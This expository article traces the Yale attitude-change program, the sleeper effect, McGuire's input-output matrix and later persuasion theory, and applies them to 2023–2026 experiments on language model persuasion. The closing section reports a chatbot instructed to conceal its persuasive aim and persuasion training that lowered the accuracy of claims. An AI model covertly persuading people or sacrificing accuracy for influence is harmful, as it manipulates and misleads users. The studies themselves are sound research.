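# The Yale Attitude Change Program and Its Use in Studying AI Persuasion

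## The Yale program and its experiments, 1942 to 1961

The Yale Communication and Attitude Change Program was a series of experiments on persuasion that the psychologist Carl Hovland led at Yale University from the end of the Second World War until his death in 1961. Hovland and his coworkers wanted to know who says what to whom with what effect. They changed one feature of a communication at a time and measured the effect on people's opinions. Researchers now use the same questions to sort experiments on language models, the AI systems that run chatbots. Some of those researchers cite the Yale tradition, while other experiments only fit its categories.

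An attitude is how favorably or unfavorably someone evaluates an issue, person or thing, and psychologists usually measure it with a questionnaire. Persuasion is communication meant to change what someone believes, favors or does. The receiver, whom the Yale group called the "audience", is the person whose attitude a message may change. The source, which the group called the "communicator", is the person, institution or system to which the receiver attributes the message. The message is the content, including its arguments, evidence, order and emotional appeals, and the channel is the medium and form of delivery, such as print, film or a conversation. Hovland's papers mostly report "opinions", meaning answers to particular questions, and later reviewers have pooled these with attitudes.

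### From Army films to Yale

Hovland came to persuasion from the psychology of learning. He took his doctorate at Yale in 1936 under the learning theorist Clark Hull and stayed on to teach. From 1942 to 1945 he was on leave at the War Department, where, according to Shepard's *Carl Iver Hovland* (1998), he guided some fifteen researchers who evaluated training programs and films for American troops. The university lecture notes *Mass media effects* report that the films had large effects on what soldiers knew, moderate effects on their attitudes toward the enemy and only small effects on their eagerness to die for their country.

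Hovland, Arthur Lumsdaine and Fred Sheffield published the results in 1949 as *Experiments on Mass Communication*. They kept the studies that the Social Science Research Council (SSRC) described as having "generality beyond the immediate practical objectives" of the Army. By then Hovland was back at Yale and had set up his program with help from the Rockefeller Foundation. The program supported research by more than thirty coworkers and students over more than fifteen years. They varied the credibility of the source, the order of arguments, the use of fear, the receiver's self-esteem and prior position, and the time between message and test. They shared a set of questions and methods more than a theory. Shepard quotes former members who remembered Hovland as deliberately eclectic, and untroubled when colleagues held theories that made opposite predictions.

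The questions resembled a well-known formula that the political scientist Harold Lasswell proposed in 1948 for describing any act of communication: "Who says what in which channel to whom with what effect?" Hovland, Irving Janis and Harold Kelley organized their 1953 book *Communication and Persuasion* along similar lines, with chapters on the source, the message, the receiver and the response, but they gave the channel little attention.

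The book also gave a rough account of how a receiver processes a message. The receiver must pay attention to it, comprehend it and then accept it. Attention and comprehension together make up reception, and later writers call acceptance yielding. (William McGuire, a member of the program, later expanded these steps into a much longer list.) The group drew on learning theory to explain acceptance. A message raises a question and suggests an answer, which the receiver compares with the one he or she already has. An opinion is like a habit, which people give up only when the replacement is more rewarding, so the receiver needs an incentive to accept the new answer as well as an understanding of it. The incentive can come from good reasons, the expectation of being right, the approval of other people or the prospect of escaping a danger. On this view, a trusted source matters because people expect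 to be right when they agree with an expert.

### Identical articles, different names

Hovland and Weiss (1951) reported the best-known test of that idea in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*. Earlier studies of "prestige" had mostly shown people a statement with a famous name beside it and asked whether they agreed. Hovland and Weiss wanted to vary the source and then ask for opinions without mentioning it.

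Their subjects were Yale students in an advanced history course. The students first filled in what looked like a general survey from a "National Opinion Survey Council", but the experimenters had mixed the important questions with unrelated ones. The students also rated the trustworthiness of a long list of authors and publications. Five days later the senior experimenter came to class as a guest lecturer and asked them to read a booklet of four short articles, supposedly for a survey of newspaper and magazine reading. The articles covered the sale of antihistamines without a prescription, the feasibility of an atomic submarine, the steel industry's responsibility for a steel shortage, and the future of movie theaters in the age of television.

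The name of the source appeared at the end of each article. One student might see the submarine article attributed to the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, while another saw the same text attributed to the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Each article had an affirmative and a negative version, based on essentially the same facts. Twenty-four booklets covered the combinations, each with two trusted and two distrusted sources. The students' ratings matched the intended contrast, with 93.7% of those who rated Oppenheimer calling him trustworthy, compared with 1.3% for *Pravda*.

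Students answered questions on facts and opinions right after reading and again four weeks later without warning. Attendance was voluntary, so only 61 of the 223 students who contributed to some part of the analysis attended all three sessions. Each of the 61 had read four articles, which gave 244 readings, half from trusted and half from distrusted sources. In the results, "net change" means the percentage of cases that moved toward the article's position minus the percentage that moved away.

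| | Trusted source | Distrusted source |
|---|---|---|
| Quiz answers correct, right after reading | 84.0% | 81.5% |
| Quiz answers correct, four weeks later | 64.5% | 66.7% |
| Net opinion change, right after reading | 23.0% | 6.6% |
| Further change over the next four weeks | −10.7 points | +7.4 points |
| Net opinion change after four weeks | 12.3% | 14.0% |

Students learned about as much from *Pravda* as from Oppenheimer, so the source affected acceptance but not comprehension. The source also affected how students judged the same text. Among those who did not already agree with an article's position, 50.0% thought the facts justified its conclusion when it came from a trusted source, compared with 36.7% when it came from a distrusted one.

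Results for individual topics varied considerably around these averages. For atomic submarines, the net change was 36.0% with the trusted source and zero with the distrusted one. For movie theaters, the distrusted source, a movie-gossip columnist, produced more change (16.7%) than the trusted one, *Fortune* magazine (12.9%). Hovland and Weiss noted this variation and left it for future research. They also noted that, without a neutral baseline, they could not tell whether the trusted sources had increased persuasion or the distrusted ones had reduced it.

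### The sleeper effect

After four weeks the trusted sources had lost their advantage. Ordinary forgetting was part of the reason, since agreement with the trusted sources fell, but agreement with the distrusted sources also rose. This delayed rise in the influence of a message that people at first discounted is called the sleeper effect. Hovland, Lumsdaine and Sheffield had coined the term for one of their wartime results. They had compared soldiers who watched an Army film with soldiers who did not, and on some opinions the two groups differed more after nine weeks than after five days.

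Their first explanation was that people forget who said something sooner than they forget what was said. The Yale data fit this poorly. After four weeks, 55.3% of the students who had disagreed with an untrustworthy source could still name the source, and that was the group with the poorest recall. Hovland and Weiss proposed instead that people can remember the source but stop connecting it with the content when they think about the issue. Herbert Kelman and Hovland tested this in 1953 by reminding some listeners who the speaker had been. Among those listeners, the gap between trusted and distrusted sources came back.

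The effect became standard textbook material, but about twenty years later two psychologists at Ohio State University failed to find it. Gillig and Greenwald (1974), in *Is It Time to Lay the Sleeper Effect to Rest?*, ran seven replications with 656 students in the analysis. Students watched videotaped messages against the widespread use of penicillin, against yearly medical checkups or in favor of large doses of vitamin C. In the first two replications, the distrusted source was a "nature therapist". In the later ones, the experimenters instead told students that the content was not necessarily factual. Agreement with the distrusted messages stayed about the same over the next ten to fourteen days. The study had a 95% chance of detecting a rise of half a point on a 15-point scale, so small samples are a poor explanation for the null result.

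Gillig and Greenwald then reviewed the older papers and found that no laboratory study after 1949 had reported a statistically significant rise in a distrusted source's influence. The studies had instead reported a significant difference between two trends, which can appear when the trusted source loses influence and the distrusted source's influence stays the same. This criticism also applies to Hovland and Weiss, whose significance test compared the drop of 10.7 points with the rise of 7.4 but did not test the rise on its own. Greenwald, Pratkanis and colleagues (1986) used this history to introduce an article on confirmation bias among scientists.

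In 1978 Charles Gruder and his colleagues produced a sleeper effect by putting the reason for distrust after the message. *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects* (Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues, 1988) reported seventeen follow-up experiments. In the last and clearest one, students read a 1,000-word article against the four-day work week and an editor's note that declared its conclusion false. The researchers reached 294 of the 400 students by telephone about six weeks later. Agreement had risen among those who had read the note after the article, but not among those who had read it first. Across the series, reliable effects appeared when people picked out the important arguments, then learned of a reason to distrust the message, and then immediately rated how trustworthy the source was.

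Pratkanis and colleagues argued that the message and the warning have opposing effects that both fade. If the two effects start about equally strong and the warning's fades faster, the message becomes more persuasive over time. Unlike the older idea that the link between source and content weakens, this explains why timing matters.

Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, pooled 72 data sets. They expressed change as *d*, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation, where 0.20 counts as small. Agreement with discounted messages rose over time by 0.08, the same as in control groups that had received no message, a comparison Hovland and Weiss could not make. The rise reached 0.25, reliably more than in the control groups, when receivers were able and motivated to think about the message and were given the reason to distrust it afterward.

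The delayed increase in persuasion was 0.22 when researchers used a disclaimer, such as a note calling the message false, but only 0.02 when they used a distrusted source. Timing explains some of this gap, because disclaimers always came after the message. Even when researchers named a distrusted source at the end, the increase was only 0.09, and the margin of error included zero. The sleeper effect probably exists, but the evidence is strongest for a retraction that follows a carefully read text. It is weak for the case that made the effect famous, a plausible article from a distrusted source like *Pravda*.

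### One side or two, fear, and stated conclusions

The group also varied the message. Early in 1945 the Army wanted to prepare soldiers for a long war against Japan after Germany's defeat. Hovland, Lumsdaine and Sheffield made two radio programs arguing that the war would last at least two more years. One gave only the reasons to expect a long war, and the other also acknowledged Japan's weaknesses. Overall the programs worked about equally well, but the results depended on what the men already believed. Among men who had expected a short war, the net change was 36% for the one-sided program and 48% for the two-sided one. Among men who already expected a long war, it was 52% for the one-sided program and 23% for the two-sided one.

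In 1953, Lumsdaine and Janis tested how well one-sided and two-sided messages held up after the audience heard an opposing argument. High school students heard a one-sided or two-sided program arguing that the Soviet Union could not produce atomic bombs in large numbers for at least five years. A week later, some of them heard the opposite case. Among students who heard only the first program, the one-sided version produced a net change of 64% and the two-sided version 69%. Among those who heard both programs, the figures were 2% and 61%. Hovland, Janis and Kelley concluded from the two studies that a speaker should present both sides if the audience disagrees at first or will hear the other side later, and otherwise only one. The textbook chapter *The Communication* repeats this rule.

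Later research makes the rule look less dependable. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reanalyzed meta-analyses of thirty such choices. They used the correlation *r*, where zero means that two versions persuade equally well and 0.10 is a small advantage. For two-sided against one-sided messages, the average across 107 studies was −0.002. The Yale group claimed that different audiences respond in opposite ways, which could produce an average near zero. Results did vary, and O'Keefe and Hoeken expect 95% of similar studies to fall between −0.28 and 0.27. But splitting the studies on various message choices by one or two conditions, such as the kind of audience, made the results hardly more predictable. These correlations compare versions of a message, so a value near zero does not mean that the messages failed to persuade.

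In a 1953 experiment on fear, Janis and Seymour Feshbach gave high school freshmen one of three illustrated talks on dental hygiene, with about fifty students in each group. The strongest talk dwelt on painful and disfiguring consequences of neglect, and the mildest hardly mentioned them. The strongest talk caused the most worry, but a week later the net share of students who had moved toward the recommended habits was 8% in that group, compared with 22% in the moderate group and 36% in the mild group. Janis and Feshbach suggested that people who become frightened and get no relief start to avoid or play down the threat.

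Unlike in the 1953 study, stronger threats persuaded slightly better than weaker ones across the 48 comparisons pooled in O'Keefe and Hoeken, with an average *r* of 0.10. The expected range for a single study was −0.40 to 0.55, so a result like the one from 1953 should turn up occasionally. Messages that made the recommended action look effective, or made people feel able to carry it out, had a larger average advantage of about 0.20 each. That fits the group's idea of incentives fairly well, since fear gives someone a reason to change only if the change promises relief.

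In 1952, Hovland and Wallace Mandell tested whether a speaker should state the conclusion or let listeners draw it themselves. Students heard a talk on devaluing the currency, which made the same argument with or without a stated conclusion. More than twice as many moved toward the speaker's position when he stated the conclusion. Later work also shows an advantage for stating it, but a much smaller one, with an average *r* of 0.10 across 17 studies.

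### The captive audience

The people in these experiments did not choose to receive the messages, which the group noticed early. A lecturer handed the students the booklet, and the Army played the program for the soldiers. Hovland and Weiss wrote that their results held only for a "captive audience", and they suggested repeating the study with people who control their own exposure to messages. They also expected no sleeper effect when a source is so closely tied to a position that nobody thinks of the issue without thinking of the source.

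In a 1959 article, Hovland tried to explain why experiments and surveys disagreed about persuasion. Experimenters often reported that a third to a half of their audience changed its opinion, while surveys of election campaigns found that only about 5% of voters did. Hovland thought both could be right, because the two methods studied different situations. Outside the laboratory, people mostly choose messages they already agree with, so a campaign reaches few of those it could convert. Experimenters also tend to pick issues on which opinions change easily, while surveys deal with long-held commitments such as party loyalty. Experimenters usually test people soon after the message, before friends and family can argue against it, and often work in classrooms, where students may assume the teacher approves of the message.

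Hovland wanted researchers to combine the two methods, using experiments to find causes and surveys to find out which messages people actually encounter. A figure like 23.0% from the Yale experiments therefore describes people who have already read the article and doesn't measure how many would have chosen to read it.

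## McGuire's matrix and the criticism of the Yale approach, 1968 to 2022

William McGuire began his account of persuasion with whether a message reaches a person, so that it also covered people who never see one. The account continued past opinion change to memory and action. He set it out in a table, the input-output matrix, with features of a communication on one side and the receiver's successive responses on the other.

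The five inputs are the source, the message, the channel, the receiver and the destination. McGuire used "destination" to mean the kind of change a persuader wants, such as a new belief or an action, whether immediate or later. *Disseminating research findings*, a review of advice on publicizing research, instead treats the destination as the setting in which people receive the message. Arnold, Bailey and colleagues (2022), in *Application of McGuire's Model to Weight Management Messages*, replaced destination with the "intent" of a Facebook post, such as getting readers to comment.

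The number of output steps grew over time. McGuire's 1968 version had six, which the blog post *William McGuire's Model Of Persuasion (6 Steps)* (2011) lists as exposure, attention, comprehension, acceptance, retention and action. The Communication Initiative's *Information-Processing Paradigm* describes a later version with twelve. A person must first encounter the message, attend to it, take an interest in it, understand it, learn any skills it teaches and yield to it. The person must then store the new position in memory, retrieve it later, make a decision based on it, act, find the action rewarding and make the position part of their habits. *Low literacy and written drug information* lists thirteen steps. The exact number matters little because researchers can split or merge steps to suit a study.

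The table below uses the six-step version and fills in one row, for a receiver who already knows a lot about the topic. The entries are illustrative.

| Input | Exposure | Attention | Comprehension | Yielding | Memory | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | | | | | | |
| Message | | | | | | |
| Channel | | | | | | |
| Receiver (knows the topic well) | helps | helps | helps | hurts | helps | unclear |
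| Destination | | | | | | |

People who follow economics are more likely than others to come across an article on devaluing the currency, read it and understand it, but they also know more objections to it. A researcher would therefore conclude that knowledge makes people easier to persuade if she measured only comprehension, and harder to persuade if she measured only yielding among people who had understood the article.

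### Reception times yielding

McGuire often worked with a shorter version that had only two steps, reception and yielding. The probability that a message influences someone is then

P(influence) = P(reception) × P(yielding, given reception).

Suppose a trait *x*, such as knowledge of the topic, runs from 0 to 1, the probability of reception is *x*, and the probability of yielding is 1 − *x*. Influence is then *x*(1 − *x*).

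| *x* | Reception | Yielding, given reception | Influence | Influence if everyone receives the message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

People with a moderate amount of the trait are the easiest to influence, because those with little of it mostly miss the message and those with a lot of it mostly reject it. The last column covers a simple message and a captive audience. Reception is then close to 1 for everyone, so the trait can only lower influence. If the message were difficult and nobody had reason to resist it, the trait would only raise influence.

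The model can therefore explain why studies of one trait disagree about whether it makes people easier or harder to persuade. But it can also fit almost any pattern if researchers choose the two curves after seeing the results, so a fair test has to measure reception and yielding separately. The example uses straight lines for convenience, and real curves could put the peak anywhere.

The second factor must be the probability of yielding among the people who received the message. Suppose 500 people in a town of 1,000 read an article, and 400 of the 1,000 would accept it if they read it. Multiplying 0.5 by 0.4 gives an estimate of 200 people persuaded, which is correct only if readers and non-readers are equally open to the article. If only 100 of the 400 persuadable people are among the readers, the second factor is 0.2 and the article persuades 100 people. Hovland made a similar point about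 campaigns that mostly reach people who already agree.

The same rule applies to a longer series of steps, where each probability must be conditional on success at every earlier step. If each of twelve steps keeps 90% of the people who reach it, only 28% complete all twelve. Because a campaign loses some people at every step, the final share is usually smaller than the share that passes the weakest step. The Communication Initiative's comparison of a campaign to a chain that is no stronger than its weakest link is therefore too optimistic.

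Success at an early step is therefore weak evidence of a change in behavior. The planners of VERB, an American campaign to get children to exercise, used McGuire's steps to set modest expectations. *The VERB™ Campaign Logic Model* explains that they expected to lose part of the audience at each step and so needed very high awareness to produce any measurable effect on behavior.

Researchers often measure only the early steps, because these are easier to observe. *Perceived communication effectiveness in implementation strategies* notes that ratings of how effective a message seems usually concern attention, comprehension and the other parts of reception. Arnold and colleagues scored 32 Facebook posts from a weight-loss program by the share of viewers who liked or commented on them. Apart from a few posts written by participants, the scores ranged from 7.48% to 71.50%, and discussions and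 polls scored highest. But polls, unlike video lessons, ask for a response, so the ranking is weak evidence of which posts helped anyone lose weight.

### Zaller's receive-accept model

The political scientist John Zaller used the two-step idea to explain how the public forms opinions on political issues. In *Information, Values, and Opinion*, Zaller (1991) extended it to citizens who hear two opposing streams of messages. His book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* followed in 1992. In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, Zaller (2012) listed McGuire's 1968 work among the sources of the book's key ideas, one of which was a "two-step model of attitude change".

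Zaller called his version the Receive-Accept-Sample model. The course handout *John Zaller's RAS Model* sets out its assumptions. People who are more engaged with an issue are more likely to receive messages about it. People tend to resist arguments that conflict with their political leanings, but only if they know enough to notice the conflict. The arguments they accept become "considerations", or reasons to decide an issue one way or the other. According to the lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, when a pollster asks a question, people average the considerations that come to mind.

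Political awareness takes the place of *x* here, except that awareness lowers yielding only when the message comes from the other side. A well-informed Democrat is likely to receive arguments from both parties, but to reject the Republican ones and accept the Democratic ones. The best-informed people should therefore have the most partisan opinions.

Zaller found that pattern in a 2008 survey of registered voters. Among the quarter who knew most about politics, 84% of those who wanted higher taxes on the rich also wanted few or no limits on abortion, compared with 27% of the rest. Zaller doubted that logic connects the two issues and thought people had mostly copied leaders they trusted. He acknowledged that a survey taken at one time cannot rule out other explanations. Well-informed people might have reached similar conclusions from similar values.

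Zaller still defended the core of the model in 2012 but thought his book had exaggerated its importance, because politicians cannot easily shape some opinions, such as hatred of taxes. He was also troubled by the political scientist Gabriel Lenz's finding that voters adopted their party leaders' positions on major issues but gave those positions little weight when choosing whom to vote for. In McGuire's terms, the messages had produced yielding but little action. Researchers have since used receive-accept reasoning to estimate what AI persuasion campaigns would cost.

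### What people think matters more than what they recall

People who remember more of a message are often no more persuaded by it, though they should be if persuasion depends on reception. The similar quiz scores for trusted and distrusted sources at Yale had already suggested this.

In 1968 Anthony Greenwald proposed that people persuade themselves with the thoughts they have while reading or listening. This became known as cognitive response theory. Under this theory, someone who remembers every argument but thought of a rebuttal to each one will not be persuaded, while someone who has forgotten the arguments may still remember their own favorable reaction. To measure these thoughts, researchers ask people to list what went through their minds, then count the favorable and unfavorable ones.

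On the reception account, a distraction such as noise or a second task should reduce persuasion because it makes a message harder to take in. In experiments, distraction often increased persuasion, apparently because distracted people were worse at arguing back. Richard Petty, Gary Wells and Timothy Brock showed in 1976 that distraction made weak arguments more persuasive and strong ones less persuasive, as one would expect if it interrupts whatever thoughts a person would otherwise have had.

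Comprehension still matters, since nobody can evaluate an argument without understanding it. Several studies from the 1970s found that better comprehension increased persuasion. The theory mainly changes what a researcher should measure between comprehension and yielding. McGuire's longer lists include a step for this, in which the receiver generates thoughts related to the message.

### Agreeing without following the argument

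A harder problem is that people can skip parts of the chain. Someone may see that a respected physicist wrote an article and agree with its conclusion without working through the reasoning. McGuire recognized this in 1969, when he described a "lazy organism" that uses the source as a cue "without really absorbing the arguments used". But his matrix included no rule for when people would behave this way.

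Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, distinguished two ways people process a persuasive message. In systematic processing, they examine the arguments. In heuristic processing, they rely on a simple rule such as "experts are usually right" or "I generally agree with people I like". These rules save effort but lead to more mistakes, so Chaiken predicted that people would examine the arguments when being right matters to them.

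Chaiken had 207 students at the University of Massachusetts read an interview with a university administrator who argued either that people should sleep much less than eight hours a night or that the university should switch to trimesters. He gave either two arguments or six. Earlier in the interview, he had either praised undergraduates as responsible and mature or called them irresponsible and immature. Some students expected to discuss his topic at a later session, which gave them a reason to think about it, while others expected to discuss a different topic.

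Students who expected to discuss the topic changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two, regardless of whether the administrator was likable. Among the other students, opinion change depended on the administrator's likability rather than the number of arguments. When Chaiken's assistants telephoned the students about ten days later, opinion change based on the arguments had lasted better than change based on the source.

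A second experiment compared one argument from a likable person with five from an unlikable one. Students for whom the issue was unimportant were clearly more persuaded by the likable person's single argument. Those for whom it was important were only slightly more persuaded by the unlikable person's five, so the evidence for systematic processing was weaker than in the first experiment.

These results suggest that a famous name may have had an unusually large effect on the Yale students in the 1951 experiment, and that this effect may have been unusually likely to fade. The students had little personal stake in antihistamines or atomic submarines and no reason to expect a discussion.

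### One variable, several roles

Petty and John Cacioppo developed a similar theory, the elaboration likelihood model, which they set out in full in 1986. Elaboration means thinking about the arguments in a message, and how likely people are to do it depends on whether they have both the motivation and the ability. The model's two routes to persuasion are the ends of a continuum. People who think a lot follow the central route, where the quality of the arguments decides the outcome, while people who think little follow the peripheral route, where simple cues such as the source's reputation matter more.

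The model also explains why it is not enough to list variables in McGuire's table as helping or hurting persuasion, since the same variable can affect persuasion in different ways. For example, when people are hardly thinking, a source's expertise can be a cue that the conclusion is right. When they are unsure whether a message deserves their attention, it can lead them to read more carefully, which helps a strong argument and hurts a weak one. When they are already thinking hard, it can bias how they interpret ambiguous evidence or count as evidence itself, as a witness's training does in court.

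Later evidence fits the general idea but not every detail. *A Framework for the Study of Persuasion* (Druckman, 2021) describes a study in which Kevin Arceneaux and Ryan Vander Wielen gave people party positions and arguments about environmental policy. Those who thought more about the issue followed the arguments, while those who thought less followed their party. On health care, a more prominent issue, even people who put little thought into it followed the arguments.

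The theory's flexibility creates the same problem as McGuire's two curves. If expertise can help or hurt by several routes, a researcher can explain any result after seeing it. The theory's predictions are informative only when the researcher establishes beforehand how much people are likely to think and how strong the arguments are.

### Keeping features and effects apart

Researchers have also confused the two sides of the matrix by defining a message by its effects. A "strong fear appeal" can mean a text with graphic descriptions of disease or a text that frightens people. O'Keefe (2003) argued in *Message Properties, Mediating States, and Manipulation Checks* that only the first kind of definition is useful. Writers can put graphic descriptions into a text, but advice to "write something frightening" leaves them to work out how.

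O'Keefe illustrated the point with message length. Suppose a researcher compares a long message with a short one and asks readers how long each seemed. If the readers notice no difference, the messages still differ in length. The answers reflect the readers' perceptions. In the same way, asking people how frightened they feel measures their response to a message and cannot show whether the message contained graphic descriptions.

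Separating a message's content from the fear it causes allows a researcher to ask whether graphic descriptions persuade, whether frightened people are more easily persuaded, and whether the descriptions persuade *because* they frighten people. Answering the last question requires data on the text, the fear and the opinion. O'Keefe found that studies of guilt appeals had often collected the equivalent data, but reported only that the message made people feel guiltier and whether it persuaded them, not whether the people who felt guiltier were the ones who changed their minds. The 1953 dental experiment largely avoided the problem, since Janis and Feshbach varied what the talks described and measured the students' worry separately.

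### When studies contradict each other

By 2021 the literature on political persuasion was enormous, and many of its conclusions seemed incompatible. Druckman collected several such pairs. David Broockman and Daniel Butler had found that politicians can shift opinion just by announcing a position, while Matthew Stanley and colleagues had found that people mostly stick to their initial views whatever reasons they read. Other studies disagreed about whether election campaigns persuade anyone and how long the effects last.

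Druckman thought the familiar list of source, message, receiver and channel left out too many of the differences between persuasion studies. He proposed that researchers describe each study by its actors, treatments, outcomes and settings. The actors category covers the speaker's motives and the receiver's effort, goals and prior attitudes. Treatments include the topic, which is missing from the older list. Outcomes can be emotions, identities or behavior as well as attitudes, and settings include competition from other speakers, the passage of time and the surrounding culture.

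The scheme makes the contradiction between the first pair of studies look smaller. Broockman and Butler worked with legislators who wrote to their own constituents. Stanley and colleagues gave people lists of reasons about fracking, drone strikes and other issues that few people follow closely, with no politician or party attached. Druckman asks whether those people would have changed their positions if the opposing reasons had come from their own party.

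He also warns that when a message changes nobody's mind, researchers are often too quick to conclude that people were defending their identity. The message may simply have been unconvincing. To tell which explanation is right, a researcher has to measure people's motives or change them experimentally.

Druckman's review includes Alexander Coppock's finding that political messages often move people of different parties, ages and levels of education in the same direction and by about the same amount. This fits poorly with both McGuire's and Zaller's accounts. When nearly everyone in an experiment receives the message, the reception-yielding model predicts that better-informed people will move less. Education is only a rough measure of political knowledge, but Coppock's results suggest that yielding may vary less between people than the model assumes.

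Druckman offered his framework to help compare studies, not to replace theories such as the elaboration likelihood model. Like the matrix, the framework identifies differences that could matter but doesn't predict which ones will.

### The matrix as a checklist

McGuire put the matrix to practical use. In *Developing Effective Persuasion Campaigns*, McGuire (1999) recalled advising marketing and media companies in the 1960s and 1970s and public health bodies in the 1980s and 1990s. In his seven-step procedure for planning a campaign, the matrix was a tool for constructing the message. It works well for this because a planner who goes through the rows and columns will notice if an audience never sees the leaflet, or if people like a slogan but cannot act on it.

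Many users of McGuire's matrix leave parts of it out. *Disseminating research findings* examined twenty frameworks for spreading research results and judged that thirteen drew on the matrix, explicitly or implicitly. Only three of the thirteen covered all five inputs. Arnold and colleagues found only a few studies that had used the whole matrix, and their own study used the inputs with a single measure of response.

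The checklist is just as useful for reading an experiment. Hovland and Weiss varied the source and measured comprehension, yielding and memory, but not exposure or action. Researchers most easily forget exposure, according to *Improving Health Literacy Responsiveness*, because the experimenter usually hands people the message. In twelve British pharmacies where customers could choose whether to take a health leaflet, uptake ranged from 50% to 72%.

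## Language model experiments sorted by the Yale questions, 2023 to 2026

The same checklist works for experiments on language models, but few researchers who run them mention the Yale program. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) are an exception. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, they cite Hovland and Weiss's 1951 experiment as foundational work that explains influence through the source, message, channel and receiver. Their own experiment varies only the message, by changing the training of the model that writes it.

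Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, use the same four categories of source, message, channel and receiver, but take them from a scheme David Berlo published in 1960, not from Hovland. With language models as the receivers, they tried to talk six models out of correct answers to yes-or-no questions on general facts, medicine and hate speech. They varied every category except the channel. They changed the source by attributing the persuasion to a supervisor or to a member of the model's own group, and the message by making it politer or adding statistics. They changed the receiver by giving the model standing instructions about its self-esteem or its tendency toward confirmation bias.

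The effects differed from model to model. On general facts, GPT-4o-mini withstood ordinary persuasion on 84.0% of questions, but only 64.5% when it had the self-esteem instructions. The same instructions raised Qwen 2.5-7B's figure from 57.9% to 62.0%. Telling a model that it has low self-esteem doesn't give it human psychology, so these results are weak evidence about human receivers.

Other researchers hold some of the factors fixed without mentioning Yale. *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Singh, Singla and colleagues, 2024), an early benchmark, quoted a version of Lasswell's formula and then tried to isolate the effect of content. It paired tweets that the same company had posted within 45 days of each other, with similar meanings but different numbers of likes. This kept the speaker and channel the same, and the audience and timing nearly the same. But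 likes are a weak measure of persuasion, because people can like a tweet they already agreed with.

*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), a survey of studies up to October 2025, sorts the field by five factors of its own: the degree of interaction, the model's size and ability, AI labels, the prompt (the instructions given to the model) and personalization. Most of these fit the Yale list, but model size is an exception because it affects the receiver only through the messages the model writes. Explicit uses of the Yale categories seem to be rare, though nobody appears to have counted them. Studies more often start from the elaboration likelihood model.

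### Source: AI labels and persuasive intent

An experimenter can change the apparent source of a message without changing the text, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) did something similar with a chatbot in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. Their experiment fits the source category, but they based it on later theories of how people recognize persuasion attempts. In July 2026, 1,500 UK adults each talked with a chatbot for two to six turns about one of 60 policy issues. The chatbot argued for a policy with facts and evidence and was instructed to hide its goal.

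One group saw no label, and a second saw an "AI-generated" label before and during the conversation. A third group saw the label and the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method and the order to conceal its aim. On a 100-point scale, support for the policy rose by 12.6 points with no label, 13.1 with the label alone and 6.3 with both the label and the instructions.

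The label made practically no difference, with a margin of error of about two points. Afterward, 97.8% of the second group recalled seeing it. But 98% to 99% of people in every group, including the one without a label, knew they had talked to an AI, so the label gave them almost no new information.

People who saw the full disclosure rated the conversation as more manipulative, argued back more and favored stronger penalties for the campaign behind it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked about arguing back only after measuring attitudes, so they could not show that it caused the smaller shift. They also could not tell which part of the disclosure mattered, because the position, method and concealment appeared together.

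The disclosure resembles the disclaimers in the sleeper-effect experiments. But the disclosure came before the message, so those experiments give little reason to expect its influence to fade faster than the chatbot's. Checking this would require surveying the same people again later.

The experiment ended two days before Article 50 of the EU AI Act began to apply on August 2, 2026. It requires chatbot providers to ensure that users know they are interacting with an AI system. The results suggest that this notice does little to protect people from persuasion when they already know they are talking to an AI. It may be more useful on social media, where readers often cannot tell who or what wrote a post.

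Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest that chatbots should also disclose their purpose, along the lines of EU rules that require political advertisements to name their sponsors. Such a disclosure works only if the organization behind the chatbot is honest. It could also have a different effect outside an experiment, since real users might leave as soon as they read it, while participants had to stay for at least two turns.

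Noels and colleagues describe several earlier studies in which people judged the same text less persuasive, or its source less competent, when it carried an AI label. In one of these, readers were still just as willing to use the advice. Labels may affect ratings of a text more than they affect attitude change, which is a separate output in McGuire's matrix.

### Message: training, prompts and facts

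Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger study of what makes models persuasive, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They organized it around model size, training and strategy, which all fit the Yale group's message category because they change what the model writes. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 adults in the UK talked with one of 19 models. The conversations covered 707 political issues and lasted nine minutes on average. In the average condition, they moved opinions by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, relative to a control group.

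Developers first train a language model on a very large amount of text, then train it further to be a useful assistant. Hackenburg and colleagues added two kinds of training aimed at persuasion. In the first, models learned to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. In the second, a separate "reward model" predicted which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive, and the chatbot sent that one.

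| Change | Effect on persuasion (points) | Effect on share of claims rated accurate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the first stage of training | +1.59 | Mixed |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.50 | −12.5 |
| Reward model (open models) | +2.32 | −2.2 |
| Imitating persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.26, not significant | +4.9 |
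| Prompt to use facts and evidence | +2.29 | −16 for the newer GPT-4o |
| Information about the receiver | +0.43 | Not reported |

A tenfold increase in computing power raised persuasiveness by less than half the difference between two versions of GPT-4o. With the reward model, a small open model became at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o, so someone without access to the largest systems could still build a persuasive one.

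The prompt to use facts and evidence was the most persuasive of the eight that the researchers tried, though it may not be the best for every model. Some techniques from research on human persuasion, such as reframing an issue in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. Across the prompts, each additional checkable claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion between all the conditions in the study.

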